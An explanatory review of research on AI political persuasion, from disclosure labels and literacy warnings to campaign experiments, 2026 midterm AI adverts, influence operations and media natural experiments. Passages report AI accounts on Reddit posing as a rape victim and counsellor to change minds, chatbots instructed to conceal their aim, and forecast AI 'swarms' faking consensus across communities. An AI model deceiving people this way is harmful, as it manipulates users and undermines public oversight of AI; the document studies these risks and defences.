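People in a persuasive conversation may be able to protect themselves if they know what is happening. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this approach on 1,500 British adults, who each talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies.

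People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI, so the label gave no measurable protection. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but it added little information because 98% to 99% of people in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* had similarly found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

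A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their views moved only 6.3 points. They argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, but they did not end the conversation sooner. In ordinary life, some people would presumably refuse to talk to the chatbot at all, which would protect them further.

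This kind of disclosure depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want regulators to be able to audit it. Disclosure would do nothing against a covert campaign that ignored the rules, or against an AI that hid its goals from its own developers.

People can be given a general warning about chatbots without the persuader's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a few sentences explaining that chatbots can sound confident while being wrong, that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, these warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Adding which side the chatbot would argue made no clear difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI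 in general.

The reduction may be smaller than that figure. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results of their two experiments in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the average shift by about 2.1 points. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so this would be a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the experiments differently, and unwarned participants moved by very different amounts in each. On either calculation, the chatbot kept a good part of its influence despite the warning.

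Distrust based on party loyalty also protects people, but less selectively. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT an economic belief they held but most economists reject, such as the idea that rent control brings the benefits its supporters claim. ChatGPT, which was told to be truthful, argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. This reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

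These participants wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more, and afterwards they were less willing to have such a conversation again. If AI became a partisan issue, many voters might resist chatbots in this way without any training. But here the distrust made people hold on to mistaken beliefs. The same reaction could lead them to dismiss an AI that correctly warned them about a dangerous system or exposed another AI's lies. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning had this drawback, and they call for research on how to make people more discerning without making them sceptical of accurate AI.

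In all three studies, people saw the message just before they talked with the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that a warning people see every day may lose its effect as they get used to it. A lesson from months earlier may also not come to mind when someone needs it.

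## What have campaigns and covert operations achieved?

Attempts to persuade whole electorates usually achieve very little. Shortly before an American general election, contact from a campaign changes almost nobody's vote, though it can shift the result of a ballot measure by a few points. Campaigns and foreign governments now use AI to persuade voters, and there is no good evidence that it has changed an election's outcome. But the evidence consists mostly of spending totals, reply rates and election results, which are poor measures of persuasion. In one covert experiment on Reddit, AI accounts changed people's minds more often than nearly all human users did.

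### Canvassing, phone calls and mail

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine new studies. In these studies, real campaigns chose whom to contact and what to say. The table gives the average effects in the 40 earlier experiments.

| Type of contact | Average effect on the vote | 95% confidence interval |
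|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.1 points | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 points | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured again later | −0.6 points | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 points | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 points | 1.4 to 5.0 |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts in the last two months of a general election. Their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. Most of this evidence concerns mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best guess for television and online adverts is zero, but this is based on fewer studies.

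These campaigns failed even though their message reached voters, whereas the covert chatbot's message in the UBI experiment never arrived. In the new studies, canvassers from Working America talked with voters on their doorsteps, giving some the case for a candidate and others a placebo message. Across the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 SD. The same organisation had shown it could persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, when it raised support for its candidate by about 11 points.

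Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels and competing arguments. In a general election, most voters can follow their party, and by the final weeks they have already heard all they care to remember about the candidates. In a primary or ballot measure, they have no party label to follow. A result from North Carolina fits this explanation well. Canvassers' conversations about the presidential and Senate races had no detectable effect, but leaflets they handed out at the end of the same visits raised support for a candidate in a nonpartisan court election by 0.18 SD, or roughly nine percentage points.

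Timing matters too. In late August 2016, Working America's visits in Ohio increased support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points. The effect had vanished by election day, and visits closer to the election did not reproduce it.

In a contest between parties, an AI that waited until the final days to talk to voters would therefore reach them when they are hardest to persuade. This would not apply to a referendum on an AI law unless the parties had taken sides on it.

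Campaigns can sometimes improve on these results by finding out who is persuadable. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign and then concentrated on the kinds of voters who had responded. Kalla and Broockman report in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* that, in one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. They are cautious about it because only some elections seem to have such groups of voters and the best results could be flukes. If the finding holds up, it could help an AI more than a human campaign, since an AI that talks to millions of people could run such experiments continuously.

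### Advertising, even in large amounts

Campaign adverts have little effect even when people have to watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two of 49 real campaign adverts or, in the control group, an advert for car insurance. On average, a campaign advert moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved their intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

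Coppock and colleagues found little sign that these small averages hid large effects in opposite directions. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and in swing states and elsewhere. But the researchers compared groups, so they could have missed a few individuals who changed a great deal.

Critics of field experiments sometimes object that one more leaflet or advert is too little to matter. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in the eight months before the 2020 election. It focused on persuadable voters with low or moderate political knowledge in five closely fought states, and showed each an average of 754 adverts. The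 researchers compared 1.7 million of these voters with 288,000 similar people whom Acronym had randomly left out.

The adverts had no measurable effect on overall turnout. They raised it by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 among people who leaned towards Trump. Acronym spent roughly $4.50 per person, so each extra Biden-leaning voter cost about $1,100. The adverts may also have changed how some people voted, but Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on that. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured votes in a randomised experiment with online adverts and found a very small effect on the Democratic vote share.

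A small effect can still decide a close race if a campaign buys enough advertising. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that experiments help campaigns pick their most persuasive adverts, which are hard to identify in advance. This mainly benefits campaigns that can afford to show the winning adverts widely. AI makes it cheap to produce many versions to test, but showing them to people is still expensive.

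### AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms

Deck (2026) reports that American political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that 90% of the adverts came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. That puts known spending in 2024 at only about $60,000, so some of the growth may be due to closer counting.

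The total for 2026 is probably higher, because the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, relies on news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's viewing to find AI-generated adverts. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported that 69% of the AI-generated adverts the project had found by September had none. Even so, the known $187 million was less than 3% of all political advertising spending for the cycle, which *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put at more than $7 billion.

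Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists believe campaigns are still learning to use the technology. James Talarico, a Democrat who was the subject of more deepfakes (realistic fake videos) than most candidates, won the Senate race in Texas.

These adverts are weak evidence about the persuasion that laboratory experiments measured. Viewers cannot argue with an AI-generated advert, and in many cases AI may have supplied only the pictures. Adverts in general barely change how people vote, so AI-generated ones would probably have achieved little even if they were better than human-made ones.

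Voters may also have discounted AI-generated political content. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a March survey by Marist University in which 85% of Americans expected such content to spread misinformation about the midterms. At least 29 states prohibit or restrict the use of AI in campaign adverts.

### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. A human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

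In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand voters targeted. These voters spent longer with the chatbot than most participants in experiments do, though an hour of texting can include long gaps.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The messages came from a "virtual assistant" that offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 people responded, or about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, but that doesn't show that the chatbot helped. If each conversation had been as persuasive as those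 about college fees in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where chatbots brought about 20 people in every 100 over to their side, the group would have gained around 2,000 votes.

Companies that sell these services report better figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR, in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), that 5% to 10% of people respond. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both statements could be true if each voter received several texts, or if many replies were too brief to count as a conversation.

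Much of the difficulty comes from the channels campaigns use. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) describes automated phone calls in which a voice introduced itself as Ashley, an "artificial intelligence volunteer" for the candidate Matt Diemer. Most people hung up within seconds. The company behind the calls said that fewer than one person in ten answers an automated call, whether the voice is human or artificial. Jessica Alter, who chairs a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told NPR that political texting had worked until campaigns overused it, and that reviving channels people already hate is not the best use of AI.

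### State-linked operations

Governments that try to influence foreign publics in secret also struggle to find an audience. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations (organised, usually covert efforts to shift opinion or behaviour in a target population) that used ChatGPT and were run from countries including Russia, China and Iran. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the six-category Breakout Scale.

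The investigator Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 to grade how far an operation's material spreads.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform, among the people who first saw it |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms without catching on, or catches on with a wider audience on one |
| 3 | It catches on with wider audiences on several platforms |
| 4 | Outlets beyond social media, such as newspapers and television, report it |
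| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It provokes a government response or some other concrete action, or carries a call to violence |

A public campaign that got a country to repeal its AI laws would be in category 6. The operations in OpenAI's first report were far below that. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This fake popularity might persuade people who tend to conform, as Burtell and Woodside fear, but only if real people see it.

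These results have several limits. The first report dates from May 2024, when models were much less capable. The scale measures how many people a message reaches and who repeats it, so an operation that convinced 50 well-placed officials in private could remain in category 1. OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects among its own users, so it would miss a government running a downloadable model on its own computers.

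People can also overestimate covert operations. Some commentators have suggested that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook adverts helped to decide the 2016 US presidential election. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that the adverts affected the outcome by changing who voted, because Acronym spent about 60 times as much in 2020 and barely changed turnout.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

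Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to showing that AI can persuade people in ordinary life, but their experiment was unethical. They secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people state an opinion, invite counterarguments and acknowledge the replies that change their minds. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the AI accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of real users.

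OpenAI had earlier run a safer version of this test, in which paid contractors rated arguments written in the style of the forum. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. Linch says the Zurich researchers used the same model, so the safer test may have underestimated its persuasiveness. But the two tests may not be directly comparable, because one measured contractors' ratings and the other measured changed minds.

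The AI accounts lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The people they talked to had not agreed to take part in research and could not withdraw from a study they didn't know about. Some of the lies exploited people's sympathy for victims of violence. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

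Linch argues that the lies make the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI to seize power would lie as well. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, and ethical laboratory studies leave such lies out. But the lies also make it harder to tell what gave the AI its advantage. Most of the human users it outperformed were presumably arguing as themselves, and a person willing to invent a suitable life story for every discussion might have done better too.

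The forum also supplied a willing audience, which is what campaigns find hardest to get. People who post there have invited strangers to change their views, so they are ready to read long replies and admit they were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that AI can persuade willing people who don't know they are in a study, but not that it could find enough of them to change what a country does.

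### Is AI persuasion absent from the wild?

Tadepalli draws on much of this record to argue that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to technology that persuades better than the best humans, its effects should be visible. He finds none in elections or on social media, and concludes that success in experiments does not carry over to the real world. He thinks this is because participants in experiments have volunteered their attention and probably do not hold their views very strongly, whereas most people in daily life are trying to avoid being persuaded. He limits the argument to AI that communicates information and opinions directly, so it does not cover an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

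His explanation is well supported. The low reply rates to texts are direct evidence that attention is scarce, and they are consistent with the results of the UBI experiment. His inference from the lack of visible effects is weaker.

He finds the polling evidence most compelling. Republicans ran most of the AI advertising, so if it had worked, they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

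Many things cause polling errors, and the effect he was looking for would probably have been too small to see. If the AI-generated adverts had brought in voters at the same cost as Acronym's did among people who leaned towards Biden, $1,100 per vote, then $187 million would have produced about 170,000 votes, or less than 0.2 percentage points in an electorate of 100 million. Adverts ten times as effective would have added less than two points. A four-point polling error in the other direction could have hidden either effect. Polling errors could also reveal only late persuasion, because the polls would already have included anyone the adverts had won over earlier.

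Working America's canvassers persuaded almost nobody in the last weeks of the 2016 campaign, but they had persuaded people in Philadelphia the year before, so the 2016 result doesn't show that they were unable to persuade. Likewise, an AI that achieved nothing in a general election might be a good persuader in an unfavourable setting.

Tadepalli also doubts that anyone has seen a fake account change a person's mind online, even though a watchdog group found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against limits on chip exports. But people can only count the fake accounts they recognise. The Reddit users whom the Zurich accounts persuaded would probably also have said they had never seen this happen.

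A covert operation can hide who is behind a message, but it can't indefinitely hide a large change in public opinion. If it turned millions of people against a law, polls on that law would move, even if analysts blamed something else. The lack of any known case is therefore fairly good evidence that AI has not yet converted a majority anywhere. It is much weaker evidence that AI has not persuaded a few officials or a small group of recruits, because polls would not show their change of mind.

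Campaigns have also had little time to learn how to use chatbots. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, launched in 2025 and worked on ten campaigns that year. By July 2026 it had signed up roughly half of the 100 or more campaigns it was aiming for, according to NPR. The Wisconsin chatbot used only material from the group that hired Convos, which probably made it safer but may have made it less persuasive than an unrestricted model.

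Linch gives more weight to AI's modest effects in the world than to its wins in experiments, and rates its overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional. This conflicts with the experiments less than it seems to, because Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as part of persuasion. The experiments in which AI beat debaters and canvassers tested only the ability to change the minds of people who had already agreed to talk.

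A campaign could test this by randomly withholding its chatbot from some voters, as Acronym did with its adverts, and then surveying everyone just before the vote. Ballot measures would be the best place to try it, because human campaigners have moved votes on them by about three points among the people they contacted. If a chatbot did no better among the people who replied to it, its advantage in experiments would not have carried over to a real campaign. If it moved them by ten or twenty points but only 1% replied, the main obstacle would be getting people to talk to it.

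## Does a divided information ecosystem resist mass persuasion?

A divided information ecosystem makes it harder for anyone to convert a majority, because each message reaches fewer people and opponents can reply to it. It also makes it harder for a society to agree on anything, including what to do about a dangerous AI system. In studies of Germany and Russia, where few stations carried political news, broadcasting shifted election results by about three to nine percentage points. In the United States, where viewers had many channels, a new partisan channel shifted results by less than one point. Even a state monopoly on radio did not persuade everyone, and in some German cities Nazi propaganda backfired.

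An information ecosystem consists of the outlets, platforms, chatbots and personal contacts from which people learn about the world. It is fragmented when people are divided among many separate sources and audiences.

### How division could protect a society

The simplest protection is that no single channel reaches everyone. A campaign aimed at a whole country has to get into many newspapers, feeds, podcasts and group chats, and its opponents have channels of their own. People also trust different sources, so a speaker who persuades one audience may put another off.

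Many people avoid politics when they can watch something else. *The Fox News Effect*, by DellaVigna and Kaplan, cites a finding by the political scientist Markus Prior that the spread of American cable television in the 1970s reduced voter turnout. Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson argue that partisan television persuades fewer people at home than in laboratories, because viewers at home can change the channel. But people who avoid propaganda this way also miss warnings. Someone who tunes out the arguments against an AI law may also miss news of the incident that made the law necessary.

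Opposing voices help people resist persuasion only if people hear them. In *Two-sided information flows*, a chapter of his book on mass opinion, Zaller (1992) distinguishes one-sided flows, in which nearly every message pushes opinion the same way, from two-sided flows, in which a dominant message competes with a weaker one. Flows are often heavily one-sided for a while but rarely completely one-sided for long. Even during the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales, some Republican senators defended President Reagan, and they may have limited the damage to his approval ratings.

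*The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) describes an almost entirely one-sided flow of information. In 1971 President Nixon unexpectedly imposed wage and price controls, and commentators across the political spectrum welcomed them. Support among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Support among Democratic activists, who had already tended to favour controls, hardly changed, while support among the general public rose by about 10 percentage points.

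Nobody had a monopoly on American news in 1971, but the coverage was one-sided because the people who might have objected agreed with the president. A diverse press therefore does little to protect an AI law unless some prominent people are willing to defend that law.

A quiet reply also protects people who follow politics closely better than those who do not. Suppose a campaign against an AI law reaches 80% of close followers and 40% of everyone else, while the reply reaches 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. For every four people who hear the campaign, three hear the reply among close followers, but only one does among the rest. Inattentive people are less likely to hear the campaign, but most of those who do will not hear the reply.

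### What the protection is worth

As a made-up example of how reach and replies combine, suppose a message moves the people who hear it by 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. If it goes out on one channel that reaches 60% of the population and nobody answers it, average opinion moves by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

The population could instead be divided into ten equal audiences that do not overlap. If the attacker reaches 60% of the people in each of just three audiences, and replies halve the effect from 10 points to 5, the average shift across the population is 0.3 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.9 points.

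| Audiences the attacker enters | Shift with no reply | Shift when replies halve the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population through one channel | 6 points | 3 points |
| Three of ten separate audiences | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| All ten separate audiences | 6 points | 3 points |

Most of the protection comes from the seven audiences that the attacker could not reach. If AI made it easy to reach all ten, that protection would disappear and only replies would still help. Replies have to reach the same audiences as the original message, which is harder when the audiences are separate. A campaign that reached all ten and met no reply in any of them would do as well as one that controlled the only channel.

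The average also doesn't show where opinion changes. In the 0.9-point case, opinion moves by 3 points in three audiences and not at all in the other seven. A shift like this would rarely decide a national referendum, but it could matter if the three audiences were the core supporters of one party.

### When one side controlled the airwaves

Economists have tested these ideas with natural experiments, in which geography or accident determines who receives a message. They compare places that could receive a station with similar places that could not.

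German radio changed its political slant twice in four years. Until 1929 its programmes were mainly cultural and educational. The Weimar government then added political news that favoured it, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared election results in districts with stronger and weaker signals. Reception had no detectable effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, before radio carried political news, which makes it less likely that the later differences in voting between these districts already existed.

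Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, radio raised the party's share by an estimated 2.9 points, from 41.0% to 43.9%. This is a smaller effect than the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, claimed that year when he said the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Political violence and the arrest of Communist leaders also helped the party. Radio may have had a larger effect on recruitment, accounting for an estimated 58% of the people who joined the party in the first two months of Nazi broadcasting.

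Hitler gained control of radio without persuading a majority. The Nazi vote had fallen to 33.1% in November 1932, and he became chancellor through negotiations among a few politicians who hoped to constrain him. The government's control of radio had held the Nazis back for three years, but it passed to them when he took office.

Evidence from Russia suggests that a single dissenting television channel with a large audience can make a big difference to an election. In the 1999 parliamentary election, about three-quarters of the population could receive the only national channel independent of the government. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, estimate that the channel reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

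American viewers already had several sources of national television news when the conservative Fox News Channel launched in 1996. Local cable companies adopted it at different times, often for reasons unrelated to local politics, so DellaVigna and Kaplan could compare 9,256 towns with and without it. By the 2000 presidential election, Fox had raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that carried it. An earlier draft found no effect. The result changed mainly because the researchers gave larger towns more weight and dropped towns with unreliable data.

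The effect was small, but it may have changed the result in Florida. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox shifted about 10,800 votes in the state, which George W. Bush won by 537.

They also found that the effect was 0.13 to 0.19 points smaller for every ten additional cable channels in a town, although the lower estimate could be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence here that more choice weakens a message's effect, but the reason is unclear. Viewers with more channels may have heard more balanced news, or they may have watched less Fox. The second seems more likely, because CNN and the network news were available in every town.

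In Rwanda, radio was the only source of news for most people. During the 1994 genocide, the station RTLM urged the Hutu majority to kill the Tutsi minority. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in a nearly random pattern, so Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, could estimate the station's effect by comparing reception in each village with the number of people whom courts later prosecuted for violence. He attributes the participation of some 51,000 people, about 10% of those who took part in the genocide, to the station. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect.

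Besides making arguments, the Rwandan radio station RTLM made clear that the government wanted the killings and would not punish them, so some people may have acted on that knowledge without changing their views. The study of its effects measured where people could receive the station rather than who listened to it.

| Case | Other sources | Estimated effect of the broadcasts | Share of the audience persuaded |
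|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930 | Newspapers and rallies, but no opposing radio | Nazi vote 4.1 points lower | 36.8% |
| Germany, March 1933 | The same, under growing repression | Nazi vote 2.9 points higher | 9.8% |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Few newspapers in rural areas; a second, less extreme station | About 10% of participation in the violence | No comparable estimate |
| Russia, 1999 | National channels tied to the government | Government party's vote 8.9 points lower | 65% |
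| United States, 2000 | CNN, network news and other cable channels | Republican vote 0.4 to 0.7 points higher where Fox was available | 3% to 28% |

### Did monopoly make people easier to persuade?

The total effect on votes was larger where people had fewer alternatives, but the share of the audience persuaded did not follow that pattern. Nazi radio persuaded 9.8% of its audience in 1933, which is within the range for Fox News, even though Fox News had plenty of competition.

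These rates are hard to compare. The German ones assume that four voters listened to each subscribed radio. The two highest rates come from messages urging people not to vote for someone, which listeners could follow by staying at home. The Nazi campaign was also short, and it concentrated on poor workers, who were less likely to own a radio. Still, nothing in these cases suggests that a monopoly gives a broadcaster special power over each listener. It more likely helps by giving the broadcaster a large audience and leaving its messages unanswered.

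Under the Nazi dictatorship, the effect of radio propaganda still depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues examined deportations of Jews, many of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, better radio reception increased both. In cities where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death in 1349, the effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In places with a Jewish community but no history of antisemitism, the broadcasts reduced both deportations and letters.

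This backlash suggests that radio changed people's minds, whether towards antisemitism or away from it. If broadcasts had only shown antisemites that they could act without punishment, denunciations would not have fallen anywhere. A campaign against AI oversight might similarly backfire among people who already distrust AI companies, though many others have no firm view that it would contradict.

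Natural experiments of this kind probably understate what a complete monopoly could do. If a broadcast reached every town equally well, researchers would have no unexposed towns to compare. These experiments can also miss what listeners pass on to people out of range.

Yanagizawa-Drott measured some of this spread. Villages' own radio coverage added about 6,000 people to the militias and their accomplices, while coverage in neighbouring villages added about 16,000. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited people nearby in person. He found no such spillover among people who took part without joining an organised group. Audiences that receive different broadcasts are therefore not necessarily separate, and organised groups may be what carries a message between them.

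### How division helps a persuader

Some defences work only if people act together, and a divided public is worse at acting together. Early in the Covid pandemic, health experts advised Americans to stay at home. Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2020) found that watching Fox News made people less likely to follow that advice. To separate the channel's influence from its viewers' existing politics, they used the channel's position in local cable line-ups, which affects how many people watch but is otherwise close to random.

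A broadcaster could weaken this response without convincing most of the country, because a virus spreads through the people who ignore the advice. The same would be true of some responses to an AI emergency. A request that every company and household disconnect a compromised system would fail if a tenth of them refused. But an order to shut down one data centre depends on only a few operators.

Division also lets a persuader tell each group a different story. A campaign could tell small businesses that an AI law protects the technology giants from competition, and tell the giants' shareholders that the same law will ruin them. In a country where everyone read the same news, somebody would soon compare the two claims. The campaign would benefit mostly from avoiding this comparison, since tailoring the message to each individual added little in the *Science* experiments on political persuasion.

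Separate audiences may also harden into separate ideologies. Kokotajlo feared that persuasion tools would leave the world with fewer but stronger ideologies. The number of ideologies could also stay the same while each became harder to leave and fewer people were trusted by more than one side. Either change would leave no one whom the whole country would believe if they warned about a dangerous AI.

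Political opinions already come in packages. In his 2012 essay, Zaller examines the best-informed quarter of registered American voters in a 2008 survey. Of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich, 84% also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. The two issues have little logical connection. Zaller thinks people adopt these combinations largely by following leaders they trust. If AI restraint became part of one side's package, many voters would judge a safety warning by who gave it.

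In Zaller's data, Democrats and Republicans differed most when they knew the most about politics, which counts against the hope that well-informed citizens would bridge the divide. These figures do not show that fragmented media caused the divide, and Zaller attributes it mostly to party leaders.

### AI personas that fake agreement

People in a divided society may be especially impressed when groups that usually disagree seem to reach the same conclusion. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI could fake such agreement using "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts. Each account keeps a lasting identity and a memory of past conversations. The accounts pursue a common goal with little human supervision, varying what they write and adjusting to people's reactions.

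A swarm could join many unrelated communities, learn the slang and concerns of each, and argue for the same conclusion in all of them, with its accounts liking each other's posts. Members of each community would see apparently independent people coming round to the view, and would hear that the other side was coming round too. This would remove the main protection in the ten-audience example, where the attacker could enter only three audiences.

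During a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the operation shows how cost and slowness limit accounts run by humans.

Fake agreement misleads people because real agreement is often good evidence. Suppose 25 people each have a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly. If they judge it independently, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If they all copy one person, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, however many there are. The accounts in a swarm appear to judge independently, but they all repeat a conclusion their operator chose in advance.

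The article is mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward, and they report no case in which a swarm changed a country's opinion. The covert Reddit experiment showed that AI accounts can pass as human and change minds on one forum, but it did not test whether many accounts could fake a consensus across several communities.

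Getting caught might not hurt the attacker much. Once people know that many accounts are fake, they may distrust the real ones, accuse each other of being bots and retreat into private groups. They could then mistake genuine alarm about an AI system for the work of another swarm. Schroeder and colleagues also see a possible benefit, since people might return to news outlets that take responsibility for what they publish.

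A good opinion poll offers a partial check. If 65% of a random sample of real people support a shutdown law, a feed in which everyone opposes it must be unrepresentative. The poll only helps people who see it and trust the organisation that ran it.

### What network models add

Network models help explain when a change stays inside one community and when it spreads. In a threshold model, a person joins in once they see enough other people do so. Yanagizawa-Drott traces formal threshold models back at least to Mark Granovetter's work in 1978.

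Suppose 100 people can all see each other. One will support a campaign after seeing one supporter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 100. At first there are no supporters, so nobody joins. If one fake supporter is added, the first person joins, then the second person sees two supporters and joins, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If the same number of people are split into ten groups of ten who see only their own group, with thresholds from one to ten in each, a single fake supporter wins over only ten people. To win over everyone, the attacker needs ten fakes, one in each group. This would be a serious obstacle for a human team that had to learn the customs of every group, but an AI might add the other nine personas with almost no extra effort.

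The outcome also depends on small details. If nobody in a group has a threshold of two, the fake supporter wins over one person and the process stops, because the next person needs to see three supporters and sees only two. An attacker who noticed this could add a second fake supporter.

A threshold model cannot predict whether a real society would tip, because nobody knows people's real thresholds and most people care more about what their friends think than about how many strangers hold a view. But it gives researchers a reason to measure how many communities an attacker can enter and how much their members rely on each other's visible support.

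Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms might work from the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins, instead of trying to win over prominent people. To study this, they propose that researchers build an artificial platform with realistic connections, posting habits and recommendations, fill it with AI agents, and release a simulated swarm to see whether their detectors catch it. They think such simulations may be the only reliable way to learn how swarms behave, because defenders cannot see how an attacker's system makes decisions.

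Simulations should be better at testing detectors than at measuring persuasion. A detector looks for patterns in what accounts do, and a simulated swarm can produce those patterns. But whether a swarm changes opinions depends on how people respond, and simulated people respond only as their model predicts, so researchers would need to check those predictions against experiments with real people.

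### Proposed remedies

Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms more expensive and easier to detect, because they do not expect any defence to stop them all. They would start with constant, publicly audited monitoring for suspicious coordination between accounts. This would spare platforms from deciding which political claims are true. But real grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and attackers could train their swarms to imitate these movements.

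Another proposal is stronger proof that accounts belong to real people. This would make it harder for attackers to enter many communities at once. It could also exclude the millions of people who lack identity documents, and endanger dissidents who need anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting verified people post anonymously. Verification alone would not be enough, because attackers can hijack verified accounts.

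Users could also have optional "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm, though a swarm might manipulate the shields by falsely reporting its opponents. Schroeder and colleagues propose using clearly labelled AI agents to reply to manipulation, but they consider this their most dangerous proposal because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent. They would permit the agents only under independent oversight and only in response to verified manipulation.

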